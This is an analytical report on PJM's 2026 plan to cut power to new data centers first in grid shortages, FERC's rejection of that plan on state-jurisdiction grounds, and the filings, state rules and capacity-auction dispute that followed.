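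The lower forecasts weaken PJM's argument that the early cuts were urgent more than they weaken the case for the rule's design. PJM had justified the plan by citing two auctions that each fell more than 6.6 GW short, but much of the second shortfall now appears to have come from demand that utilities could not support with firm commitments. Under the rule, however, the maximum cut would have shrunk along with the shortfall. With a shortfall of 630 MW, PJM could have cut at most about 800 MW of data center demand across the region, compared with roughly 8,800 MW under the July figures if there had been that much uncovered load.

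Forecast errors are harder to correct in the ordinary auction, because customers pay for capacity based on the forecast PJM uses on the day of the auction. State consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor therefore asked for the December auction to be delayed until PJM had removed data centers from its forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 19 November 2026). PJM plans to publish its new long-term forecast in January 2027. FERC's usual 60 days to act on the revised purchase end on 28 December 2026. If FERC approves the plan, PJM will set the final target on 28 April 2027.

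## August to October 2026: the objections and the federal rejection

FERC took comments on PJM's plan until 3 September 2026 and ruled on 9 October. It rejected most of the plan, including the early power cuts and the rules on Bring Your Own New Capacity. Gayed (2026) reported in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* that FERC allowed PJM only to define a Large Load as a site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and to start the Large Load Registry on 12 October.

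Neither the registry nor the 50 MW threshold affects whose power is cut first. The registry mostly requires load-serving entities, which already deal with PJM as wholesale buyers, to report facts about their customers. The 50 MW threshold was a safe choice because FERC had suggested in its June order on large users that such a definition would be reasonable. FERC rejected the 1 June 2027 date, which would have separated new sites from old ones, along with the proposed power cuts.

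FERC rejected the rest mostly because it intruded on the states' authority, according to *Strike Two* (2026), an article in the gas industry publication Marcellus Drilling News. FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory.

### Did the plan regulate retail customers?

PJM presented the early cuts as an extension of its orders for rolling blackouts, made earlier but through the same chain of command. Power Magazine quotes PJM describing the cuts as "an operational reliability resource" for use when a shortage was actually developing. On this view, PJM would run the wholesale grid, and utilities and states would decide what happened to retail customers.

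In a rolling blackout, a utility can choose among nearly all its customers, but the proposed tariff required it to make the cuts at sites that met PJM's definition. Suppose an area has 10,000 MW of demand, including 1,200 MW from uncovered data centers, and PJM asks for a 600 MW cut. The utility could decide how to divide the cut among the data centers, but PJM would already have decided to keep the other 8,800 MW on. In its July summary of the plan, PJM wrote that distributors and transmission owners "must implement" the service for new large users without enough new capacity.

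FERC objected to this selection. It wrote that several provisions "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which are retail customers. In a passage that Gayed quotes, FERC said the plan would also "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The commissioners added that the Federal Power Act "leaves to the states alone" any sale that isn't wholesale, according to a report in The Hill excerpted by SEJ.

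That last phrase echoes the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, the case about paying customers to reduce their use. The Court's reasoning included two tests that are useful for judging PJM's plan:

1. The rule must deal with something that directly affects wholesale prices.
2. The rule must not regulate retail sales themselves, although it may influence them, even strongly.

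PJM had a good case on the first test, because data centers without new supply add to a shortage in the wholesale capacity market, and that shortage had pushed the price to its cap. The second test was much harder, because the customers in the 2016 case had volunteered and state regulators could forbid them to take part. The Court called this "cooperative federalism" and noted that the states kept "the last word".

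PJM's plan gave the states no clear right to refuse it. They could approve the utilities' methods and decide who paid for any compensation, but the tariff tied the cuts to PJM's own definition of a large user.

Before PJM filed the plan, OPSI (2025), the organization of the region's state utility commissions, opposed the market monitor's request that FERC let PJM hold data centers in a queue. It warned that the request would conflict with many state-approved tariffs for large industrial customers, and that any FERC order restricting state authority over sales to those customers would violate the Act. It thought "other mandatory solutions would be more appropriate".

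Some consumer advocates took a similar position in the federal rulemaking that the Energy Secretary had started in October 2025. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate, Delaware's public advocate and the Illinois attorney general's office asked in their joint *Reply Comments* for a "cooperative federalism model", in which federal and state regulators would share responsibility for connecting large users to the grid and for cutting their power. PJM's filing, by contrast, gave the central decision to PJM and left the states to carry it out.

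PJM spent a year redesigning the proposal but kept the answer it had given critics in 2025, that utilities would choose the individual customers. FERC's ruling shows that this answer was inadequate because choosing the group is also a way of choosing the customers.

FERC's conclusion fits the 2016 decision well, but it prevents PJM from requiring utilities to start with data centers that have no power plants behind them when they cut power. In a severe shortage, PJM can order utilities to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand, and the utilities may disconnect homes, even though many data centers have generators and most homes do not. A state can require utilities to disconnect those data centers first, but PJM's region covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., and shortages usually affect more than one state.

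### Two identical data centers

PJM also had to justify treating new data centers differently from old ones. It argued that new large users were a separate class because their growth was causing the shortage and they could avoid the cuts by arranging new capacity.

Two 300 MW data centers could open on the same street, one in May 2027 and the other in July. Both would pay the same price for capacity, and neither would have brought a new power plant. On a hot afternoon in 2028, they would put the same strain on the grid, but under the proposal PJM could order cuts only at the one that opened in July. Their effect on the grid that day therefore can't be the reason for treating them differently.

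One possible reason is fair warning. A company that decides to build after PJM has published its rules can arrange new capacity, choose another region or buy more generators, while a company whose data center is already running has fewer options. This distinction is sensible for a site that opens in 2031 but much weaker for one that opens in July 2027. A data center takes two or three years to build and connect, so the owner of the 2027 site would probably have committed to it between mid-2024 and mid-2025, before PJM published even the first version of its plan.

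The argument that new sites could avoid the cuts has the same problem. New gas plants would have come too late for the first sites, so in the first few years a data center without good backup power would hardly have had the choice that PJM described.

The difference in treatment was harder to defend because new data centers would have paid the full price for capacity but received worse service than other customers who paid the same amount.

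FERC's finding on discrimination was tentative. Howland reports that FERC found the plan intrudes on state jurisdiction and "may be" discriminatory. FERC also used some cautious language on jurisdiction, such as "appear to place obligations", and The Hill reported that the plan "may violate" the Federal Power Act. The rejection was not provisional despite this caution, because PJM had the burden of proof under section 205.

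FERC also had little need to decide whether the rule was discriminatory, because a rule outside its authority fails even if it treats everyone fairly. But a new version that fixed the jurisdictional problem and kept the June 2027 date would still face the discrimination objection.

PJM could reduce that risk by separating the two groups by their lack of new supply instead of their opening date. This would be a better basis because it is closer to the problem PJM wants to solve. But applying that test to every large user would also expose older data centers and factories to early cuts, and they invested under rules that promised them ordinary service. PJM could also justify the difference by charging customers who face early cuts a lower capacity price, but that would bring back the question of who pays the rest of the bill.

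### The Southwest Power Pool comparison

PJM pointed to the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, as a precedent. That operator has developed a conditional service that lets large users connect before the grid can guarantee their supply, provided the operator can have their demand reduced when necessary. FERC cited two of its own decisions on the Southwest Power Pool in its June order about PJM.

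The precedent supports PJM on one point, that large users can receive a different kind of service from everyone else. But the Southwest Power Pool's service is optional. Large users can accept the risk of cuts in order to start early, or wait for guaranteed service. PJM would have assigned the lower priority to every new large user without enough new capacity, including those that had never asked for early service.

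PJM also had little to offer data centers in exchange. It had no clear authority to make them wait, so one in Ohio would have connected on the same date with or without the plan. For its owner, the plan added a risk and offered only possible payment for the cuts in return.

A closer comparison is a PJM case about data centers built next to power plants. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to offer them new transmission services, and FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) continued the case in June. Some of these services are "non-firm", meaning PJM can interrupt them when the grid is short of room or power. A customer that takes non-firm service pays no capacity charge, and PJM leaves that customer's demand out when it plans for future capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

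| | Non-firm service next to a power plant | PJM's proposed early cuts |
|---|---|---|
| How a data center comes under the rule | It or its supplier chooses the service | It opens after 1 June 2027 without enough new capacity |
| Pays for capacity | No | Yes |
| What PJM regulates | Use of the transmission system | The order in which retail customers lose power |

The law firm Day Pitney notes that in the December case FERC reaffirmed the states' exclusive authority over the terms of retail sales, the design of retail rates and the right to serve retail customers in a given area. FERC then created the interruptible services as forms of transmission, which it clearly regulates. So FERC had no general objection to cutting power to some data centers before other customers, but in that case somebody had to request the service first.

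### New capacity and the auction

The rejection of the rules on new capacity is harder to interpret. FERC's reasoning, which Gayed describes as "narrow and legal", was mainly about who may regulate retail customers. It does not show that FERC thought new capacity was a poor condition to set or that PJM had counted the megawatts wrongly. The main benefit of registering new capacity was an exemption from the cuts, so the rules lost most of their purpose once FERC rejected the cuts.

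Excluding uncovered data centers from the auction was different in principle, because how much capacity PJM buys is a wholesale matter that FERC regulates. But the exclusion would have been dangerous without the cuts. In the earlier example of the exclusion, ordinary customers need 10,000 MW and new data centers need another 1,000 MW. PJM buys 10,700 MW if the data centers are in the auction and 10,000 MW if they are not. The table shows who would lose power if everyone needed their full amount at once and no other capacity was available. For simplicity, each megawatt of missing capacity counts as a megawatt of lost demand.

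| | Ordinary customers lose | New data centers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in the auction, everyone shares the shortage | 273 MW | 27 MW |
| Data centers left out, with early cuts | 0 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Data centers left out, without early cuts | 909 MW | 91 MW |

If FERC had kept the exclusion and rejected only the cuts, ordinary customers would have paid less for capacity but lost more than three times as much power in such a shortage. The two parts made sense only together, at least without a state rule to cut the data centers first.

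Power producers objected to leaving data centers out of the auction for a different reason, arguing that a lower price would discourage investment. After the ruling, Gayed, who writes for investors, listed the owners of existing plants first among the winners. The producers could still be right about investment, but owners of existing plants benefit from the higher price when data centers' demand stays in the auction, even if nobody builds anything new and the shortage continues.

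Gayed argues that a deal between Google and Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, shows how contracts can bring new supply without a rule that makes data centers provide it. In the deal, announced on 6 October, three days before the ruling, Google agreed to buy 890 MW of additional output. Constellation will upgrade 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey to produce it, at a cost of more than $4.3 billion. It expects the first upgrade by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

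At PJM's 96% rating for nuclear plants, 890 MW of upgrades would provide about 854 MW of accredited capacity. Under the rejected rules, that could have covered about 925 MW of data centers, if the upgrades also increased the plants' rights to use the grid. By comparison, the July auction secured only 525 MW from all new plants and upgrades in the region.

But the deal is weak evidence against a rule. About three-quarters of the package is a 15-year agreement between Google and Constellation for 2,700 MW from existing plants, which adds nothing to the region's supply. Google had also signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and it was negotiating while PJM was threatening early cuts for companies that did not bring capacity. Few companies can afford a contract of this size, so the deal is a poor guide to what smaller developers would do.

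Gayed also uses the deal to criticize the capacity market. The upgrades cost about $4.8 million per megawatt, which he calculates would take roughly 41 years of capacity payments at the $325 cap to cover. The calculation is correct but exaggerates the problem, because it leaves out what the reactors earn by selling energy around the clock. It supports his narrower point that a one-year capacity price would not have paid for the upgrades by itself.

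### What households would have gained

PJM's strongest public argument, as the American Public Power Association summarized it, was that new large users would lose grid power before households did. A family that loses air conditioning during a heat wave usually has no backup generator, so an equal cut is likely to harm households much more than it harms new large users.

Some consumer advocates wanted stronger protection. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) backed the market monitor's complaint, arguing that an unreliable grid harms everyone who pays for reliable service. Under its approach, a data center without supply would not be connected to the grid, so nobody would need to find it and cut its power in an emergency.

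The advocates' approach would protect households better if PJM could enforce it, but it would keep a data center waiting all year to avoid a shortage that might last a few afternoons. PJM's plan would have let the data center run for the other 8,700 hours or so of the year. NRDC favored that kind of arrangement.

PJM faced a conflict between the objection about state authority and the market monitor's warning that utilities might disconnect the wrong customers. It could not guarantee that households would lose power last when it left the choice of customers to the states, but writing that guarantee into the tariff meant dictating which retail customers lost power.

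The plan would have done less to lower bills. FERC's rejection probably cost households little for the first year or two, because there would have been few new data centers to cut and little or no saving in the auction. That cost could grow after 2028, as more data centers open without their own supply.

### How much of the idea survives

FERC rejected this filing, though it had accepted the backstop purchase subject to a hearing on three disputed parts, as the energy lawyer Ben Duwve summarized. A hearing can help decide how to divide costs or how much collateral is enough, but it cannot give FERC power over retail sales. PJM also could not solve the problem by asking FERC to impose the cuts under section 206, because the same limit on federal authority applies there.

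Gayed notes that PJM may file a new version. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other grid operators proposed rules on flexible demand and bring-your-own capacity in November, so they evidently did not think FERC had ruled out the idea. Three approaches look more promising than the one FERC rejected.

The first is a voluntary service, in which PJM could offer large users a lower capacity charge or some other benefit if they agreed to early power cuts. This would fit both the 2016 decision and the services FERC has already approved. Its weakness, which Horger identified in 2025, is that too few customers may volunteer.

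PJM could also require load-serving entities that serve new data centers to buy enough capacity, and charge them if they do not. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld FERC's authority to review how much capacity New England's suppliers had to buy, partly because the states remained free to decide how to meet the requirement. A similar rule in PJM would regulate wholesale buyers. The market monitor's June plan also used load-serving entities, but it had them cut power to particular data centers as well. FERC's objection to dictating which retail customers lose power could apply equally to that part of the plan.

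The third approach would keep PJM's formula for dividing the cuts among utilities' areas but drop the instruction about which customers to cut. If PJM needed to reduce demand by 500 MW and one area had 60% of the region's uncovered data centers, PJM would assign that area 300 MW, and the state would decide whether to take it from data centers, factories or homes. A state that wanted to protect its households would have a strong reason to adopt rules before the next shortage.

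This version would be closest to the existing arrangement for rolling blackouts, so it would probably have a better chance of surviving objections about jurisdiction. Areas with many data centers could still claim discrimination. The plan would also lose the one guarantee that made it attractive to the public. If a state did nothing, its residents could face larger power cuts than before because a data center had opened nearby.

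## October to December 2026: what followed the rejection

### Who decides on cuts now

FERC rejected the early cuts on 9 October 2026, mainly because they intruded on the states' authority. Electric distributors therefore continue to decide whose power to cut in a shortage, under their states' rules. PJM can still tell each distributor how many megawatts to cut, but it can't require a distributor to start with data centers that have brought no new capacity.

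PJM had 30 days to ask FERC to reconsider, a step it must take before it can appeal to a court. It does not appear to have asked, although such requests get little news coverage. On 16 November, PJM made two large filings, one on how quickly data centers and power plants can connect and the other on how data centers respond to faults on the grid. Neither seems to revive the proposed cuts.

A data center that opens in September 2027 will therefore come under the older emergency rules, in a year for which PJM's main auction fell 6,623 MW short. The rejected step would have come just before PJM's first calls on demand response, as Power Magazine explained. Without that step, the data center could lose grid power in a shortage in four main situations:

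- Its owner has joined demand response and receives payment for being ready to cut.
- Its owner or supplier has chosen a transmission service that PJM may interrupt.
- The Department of Energy has issued an emergency order, and PJM uses it to have large users switch to backup generators.
- Its utility includes it in a rolling blackout.

The last situation depends on the utility's plan. A data center that needs hundreds of megawatts often has its own substation, so it may not be on any of the neighborhood circuits that utilities usually switch off.

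Suppose an area has 10,000 MW of demand, including 1,200 MW from new data centers, and PJM orders a 600 MW cut. If everyone shares the cut equally, each customer group loses 6% of its power. If the utility exempts the data centers, the other groups lose 6.8%. If the data centers take the whole cut, nobody else loses power.

The Large Load Registry, which FERC allowed, makes such a plan easier to write because it shows utilities and state commissions which sites have backup generators.

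### Interruptible service by choice

FERC can still approve arrangements in which a large user agrees to interruptions and gets something in return. It had begun creating these before PJM proposed the cuts. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (December 2025) covers data centers built next to power plants ("co-located loads"). The party that arranges transmission for such a data center must choose one of three services, one of which has an interim form.

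Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* uses the example of a 1,000 MW data center next to a 900 MW plant. The table shows how each service applies to that site.

| Service | What the grid must supply |
|---|---|
| Network service | All 1,000 MW |
| Interim network service | Nothing guaranteed until the necessary grid upgrades are complete, then all 1,000 MW |
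| Firm contract demand | 100 MW, if that is the amount reserved |
| Non-firm contract demand | Nothing guaranteed; power only when the grid has room |

With firm contract demand, the data center would pay for 100 MW of guaranteed transmission and take the rest of its power from the plant next door. If that plant broke down, the data center would have to reduce its demand to 100 MW, and it would need equipment that prevents it from drawing more. With non-firm contract demand, it would pay only for the transmission it used. Every co-located data center must also help pay for two services that keep the grid stable, including the ability to restart it after a blackout, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services To Accommodate Data Centers*.

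FERC left many terms of the new services undecided and opened a written hearing on eleven questions about their rates and conditions, according to *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. In its February response, PJM (2026) included rules on cutting power to these customers in an emergency and an "anti-toggling" provision, presumably to stop them from switching between services. A customer might otherwise take the cheap interruptible service in mild months and guaranteed service in July.

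On 18 June 2026 FERC acted on requests to reconsider the December order. Its decision describes the interim service as part of network service (FERC, 2026). On the same day FERC opened cases against all the regional grid operators it regulates (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). Each operator had to show that its rules for large users were lawful or change them. These cases also covered data centers with no power plant next door, which are the large majority.

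Consumer advocates from five states complained that the June order did not address who pays for the grid upgrades data centers need (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). If a new data center needs a $200 million power line and PJM spreads the cost across a region, households pay part of it even if the data center agrees to have its power interrupted.

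On 28 July, PJM (2026) asked FERC to pause the June case for 90 days and to postpone some of the work on co-located loads, which was due on 17 August. It planned to file the remaining changes by mid-November. Ninety days from 17 August fell on Sunday, 15 November, and PJM filed the next day.

### One study for data centers and power plants

PJM calls its main filing of 16 November "Fast Energization". The filing is 1,067 pages long, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Isabel Miller's *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (2026) on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax. PJM now studies new power plants, new power lines and the needs of large users in separate processes. Under the plan, it would study them together in one year instead of two.

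PJM has no connection queue for large users, as PJM Inside Lines noted in September. The new process would be the closest PJM has come to one. It would check whether the power lines were adequate, but not whether there was enough generating capacity. The market monitor had wanted a queue that checked both.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) outlines the steps:

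1. PJM runs quick screening studies to give developers and large users an early idea of what upgrades they would need.
2. Those who want to continue put up money and show that their project is ready. PJM would ask for this earlier than it does now, and its conditions would be stricter.
3. PJM studies the remaining plants and large users together.
4. States receive the cost of the upgrades that data centers require, so that they can bill the data centers for it.

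A combined study can avoid unnecessary construction. Suppose a 500 MW data center and a 500 MW gas plant want to connect at the same substation. If PJM studies them separately, it may find that the lines are too weak to supply the data center or to carry away the plant's power. If PJM studies them together, it may find that most of the plant's power will go to the data center without using those lines. Some upgrades might still be necessary, because the lines would have to supply the data center when the plant was down for repairs.

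But a combined study also makes each project depend on more of the others. If the gas plant withdraws, the data center's results are wrong and PJM has to repeat part of the work. This risk is serious because developers have withdrawn about two-thirds of the generating capacity that applied for a connection since 2020. The Data Center Coalition warned PJM's board in October that the combined process could lengthen delays, according to a Reuters report that Isabel Miller quotes. John Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, also expects it to slow connections for both plants and customers. He directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy large amounts of power. Both groups have another reason to object, because they speak for data center owners, who now face no PJM-run queue and would have to meet new conditions.

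The stricter entry conditions should reduce withdrawals, but it is hard to judge whether they are strict enough before PJM has run a study cycle with them.

Fast Energization would connect some data centers earlier if they accepted interruption. PJM would extend the idea of interim service to large users generally, so that they could take power while the grid upgrades they need were being built. For example, a 400 MW data center might be ready in 2028 but need a line that will not be finished until 2030. It could start in 2028 if it let PJM interrupt its power when the existing lines were full, then move to guaranteed service once the new line was finished. The plan also covers users that can permanently limit how much power they take from the grid. PJM's announcement does not give a maximum number of hours of interruption or a price.

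This bargain is voluntary, so it avoids the main weakness of the August plan, and unlike that plan it gives the data center something valuable. But it addresses a shortage of transmission lines rather than power plants. The interim service ends when the lines are ready, even if the region still lacks generating capacity. A data center that needs no upgrades has no reason to choose it. In 2028 such a site could take guaranteed service, bring no new capacity and face cuts no earlier than anyone else.

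Other grid operators filed responses on the same day. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, proposed agreements that would make utilities and other transmission customers responsible for all the upgrade costs its project reviews identify, according to a St. Louis Public Radio report in the same roundup. PJM would give the states the cost figures and leave the billing to them. That approach is legally safer after October, but it protects households only in states that act.

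PJM asked FERC for 60 days of public comment and a decision within 120 days, by 16 March 2027. FERC normally has 60 days for both, so PJM evidently expected a long dispute.

### Staying connected during a disturbance

PJM's other filing of 16 November responds to the accident of 22 July, when almost 3.9 GW of data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a single line. PJM wants large computing sites to "ride through" such faults, or stay connected while the voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal.

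The rule would apply to a new category, Large Computational Load, with a threshold of 50 MW. The category excludes steel mills and other factories, which the August definition of a Large Load included. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these computing sites and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

If FERC approves, the rule would take effect on 16 January 2027. A new site would have to show that it complied before connecting and operating. An existing site would have a year to comply, counted from that date or from its opening, whichever is later. The data centers involved in the July accident would have until January 2028, so a similar accident could happen in the summer of 2027.

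PJM claims that the rule would have reduced the effects of the July accident. This is plausible because the first group of data centers disconnected from the grid in response to brief dips in voltage, and the resulting high voltage then caused a second group to disconnect. If most of the first group had stayed connected, the second group might have too. PJM plans to later limit how fast a site may raise or lower its demand, which would also make planned cuts safer.

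This rule also places duties on retail customers, which was one of FERC's objections in October. But PJM has a stronger case here, because the rule governs how equipment behaves during a fault that can spread across state lines within seconds, and it does not change the order in which customers lose power. Congress also gave FERC authority in 2005 over reliability standards for users of the high-voltage grid. In July, FERC set deadlines for national standards on data centers (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*). Data center owners could still argue that PJM should wait for those standards instead of writing its own.

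### What the states can do

A state that wants data centers to lose power before homes can order its utilities to arrange it. Texas shows how this can work. Its Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more and does roughly what PJM wanted, though later in an emergency:

- Utilities must be able to disconnect large users that connect after 2025 when the grid operator orders blackouts. Critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt.
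- Before blackouts begin, and once the operator has used nearly all its other resources, it can have large users with enough backup generation either run their generators or reduce their demand.
- The operator must also set up a service that pays large users who volunteer to reduce their demand, with at least a day's notice.
- Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

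Texas could do this in one law because most of the state has its own grid, with few links to the rest of the country. FERC doesn't regulate wholesale sales there, so the legislature can set rules for both the wholesale market and retail customers. PJM's region would need separate rules in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and each set would apply only to utilities in that jurisdiction.

A hypothetical emergency illustrates the drawback of states acting separately. PJM orders two states with equal demand to cut 500 MW each. The first has 2,000 MW of data centers with backup generators and a rule that they are cut first, so its homes keep their power. The second has no data centers, so its 500 MW comes from homes and ordinary businesses. The first state's data centers could have covered the entire 1,000 MW, but the second state has no authority to order that. The August plan would have assigned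 all the cuts to the first state, because it allocated them according to where the uncovered data centers were.

Virginia matters most because it has by far the largest concentration of data centers in the region. Its regulator and the Data Center Coalition have promised model rules that would start the cuts only after demand response, as in Texas. That timing no longer conflicts with PJM's, now that PJM's earlier step is gone. Virginia's rules would protect homes from blackouts, but they wouldn't give data centers much reason to bring new capacity, since cuts that late in an emergency should be very rare.

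Some states have moved faster on who pays. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for new data centers above 25 MW in the area served by AEP Ohio, a large utility. These data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio's list of requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved a similar rate class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more, starting in January 2027. A 300 MW site would have to pay for at least 255 MW of power-line capacity and 180 MW of generation under a 14-year contract.

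These tariffs may help more than a curtailment rule in the short run because they discourage speculative projects, which have inflated PJM's forecasts and its capacity bills. They do not, however, require anyone to reduce demand in a shortage or build a power plant.

Requiring new supply is harder for a state. In Ohio, Pennsylvania and other states where customers choose their supplier, the local utility generally does not own power plants, so the state cannot simply tell it to build one. Federal law also limits how states can pay for new plants. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new gas plant a fixed price for capacity only if it sold that capacity in PJM's auction. The Court did not rule out other kinds of support, such as contracts that don't depend on the auction.

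### The auction for 2029/2030

The capacity auction for the year from June 2029 is due to start on 9 December 2026. Under PJM's August plan, it would have been the first to leave out new data centers without their own supply. On 3 September, PJM published figures that included those data centers and said it would adjust its demand curves if FERC approved the plan. FERC rejected that part of the plan along with the cuts, so the auction still uses the full forecast.

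| | 2028/2029 | 2029/2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 165,954 MW | 171,916 MW |
| Reliability requirement | 156,013 MW | 158,712 MW |
| Price cap per MW-day | $325.00 | $337.83 |
| Price floor per MW-day | $175.00 | $181.91 |

The requirement rises by less than half as much as peak demand because PJM has lowered its ratings for many plants. The lower ratings also reduce the supply. PJM (2026) calculated in August that the balance was tighter than in the previous auction, mainly because of the higher demand forecast.

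The amount of capacity that ComEd's area around Chicago can import in an emergency also fell by 68% in one year, partly because of data center growth. The price may not reflect this, because the same cap applies in every area. If the whole region clears at the cap, capacity near Chicago will earn no more than capacity anywhere else. Nobody offered price-responsive demand for this auction either.

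If PJM buys 138,318 MW of capacity, the amount it reported for the July auction, the bill would be about $17.1 billion at the price cap and $9.2 billion at the price floor. On 12 November, Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor's firm, called for a delay. It estimated that existing and expected data centers had already added $29.4 billion to customers' capacity costs, according to a Utility Dive report quoted in the Capitol Fax roundup.

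Consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked PJM's leadership on 18 November to postpone its capacity auction. The board refused, and the advocates took their request to FERC on 27 November, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They want a separate auction for data centers' demand, with the companies that need the capacity paying for it. Maryland's governor supports them.

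Paula Conboy, the board's chair, replied that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a late change would disrupt the market. She called the price cap an important safeguard and warned that leaving out data centers could mean buying less capacity. PJM's lawyers told FERC on 30 November that such a "sweeping change" could not reasonably be settled in an emergency case begun less than two weeks before the auction. They said uncertainty about data centers was no different from other forecasting uncertainty.

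That last argument is weak. The auction uses the forecast PJM published in January 2026, and utilities have since cut their expectations for large users so sharply that Jefferies thinks most of the 2028 shortage could disappear. PJM will publish its next forecast in January 2027, a few weeks after the auction. The advocates also point out that the delivery year is two and a half years away, a longer lead time than in other recent auctions, so a delay of a few months would leave sellers as much time as they had in those auctions.

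Conboy's point about buying less capacity is stronger. Without early cuts, data centers left out of the main auction would still share the available power with everyone else in a shortage. A separate auction would prevent this only if it attracted enough new supply, and the July auction had attracted very little. A short delay to use the January forecast would be less risky than removing data centers altogether.

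As of 2 December, FERC had not ruled on the advocates' request. They had asked for a quick decision because FERC may be unable to order a new auction or refund customers once this one has run.
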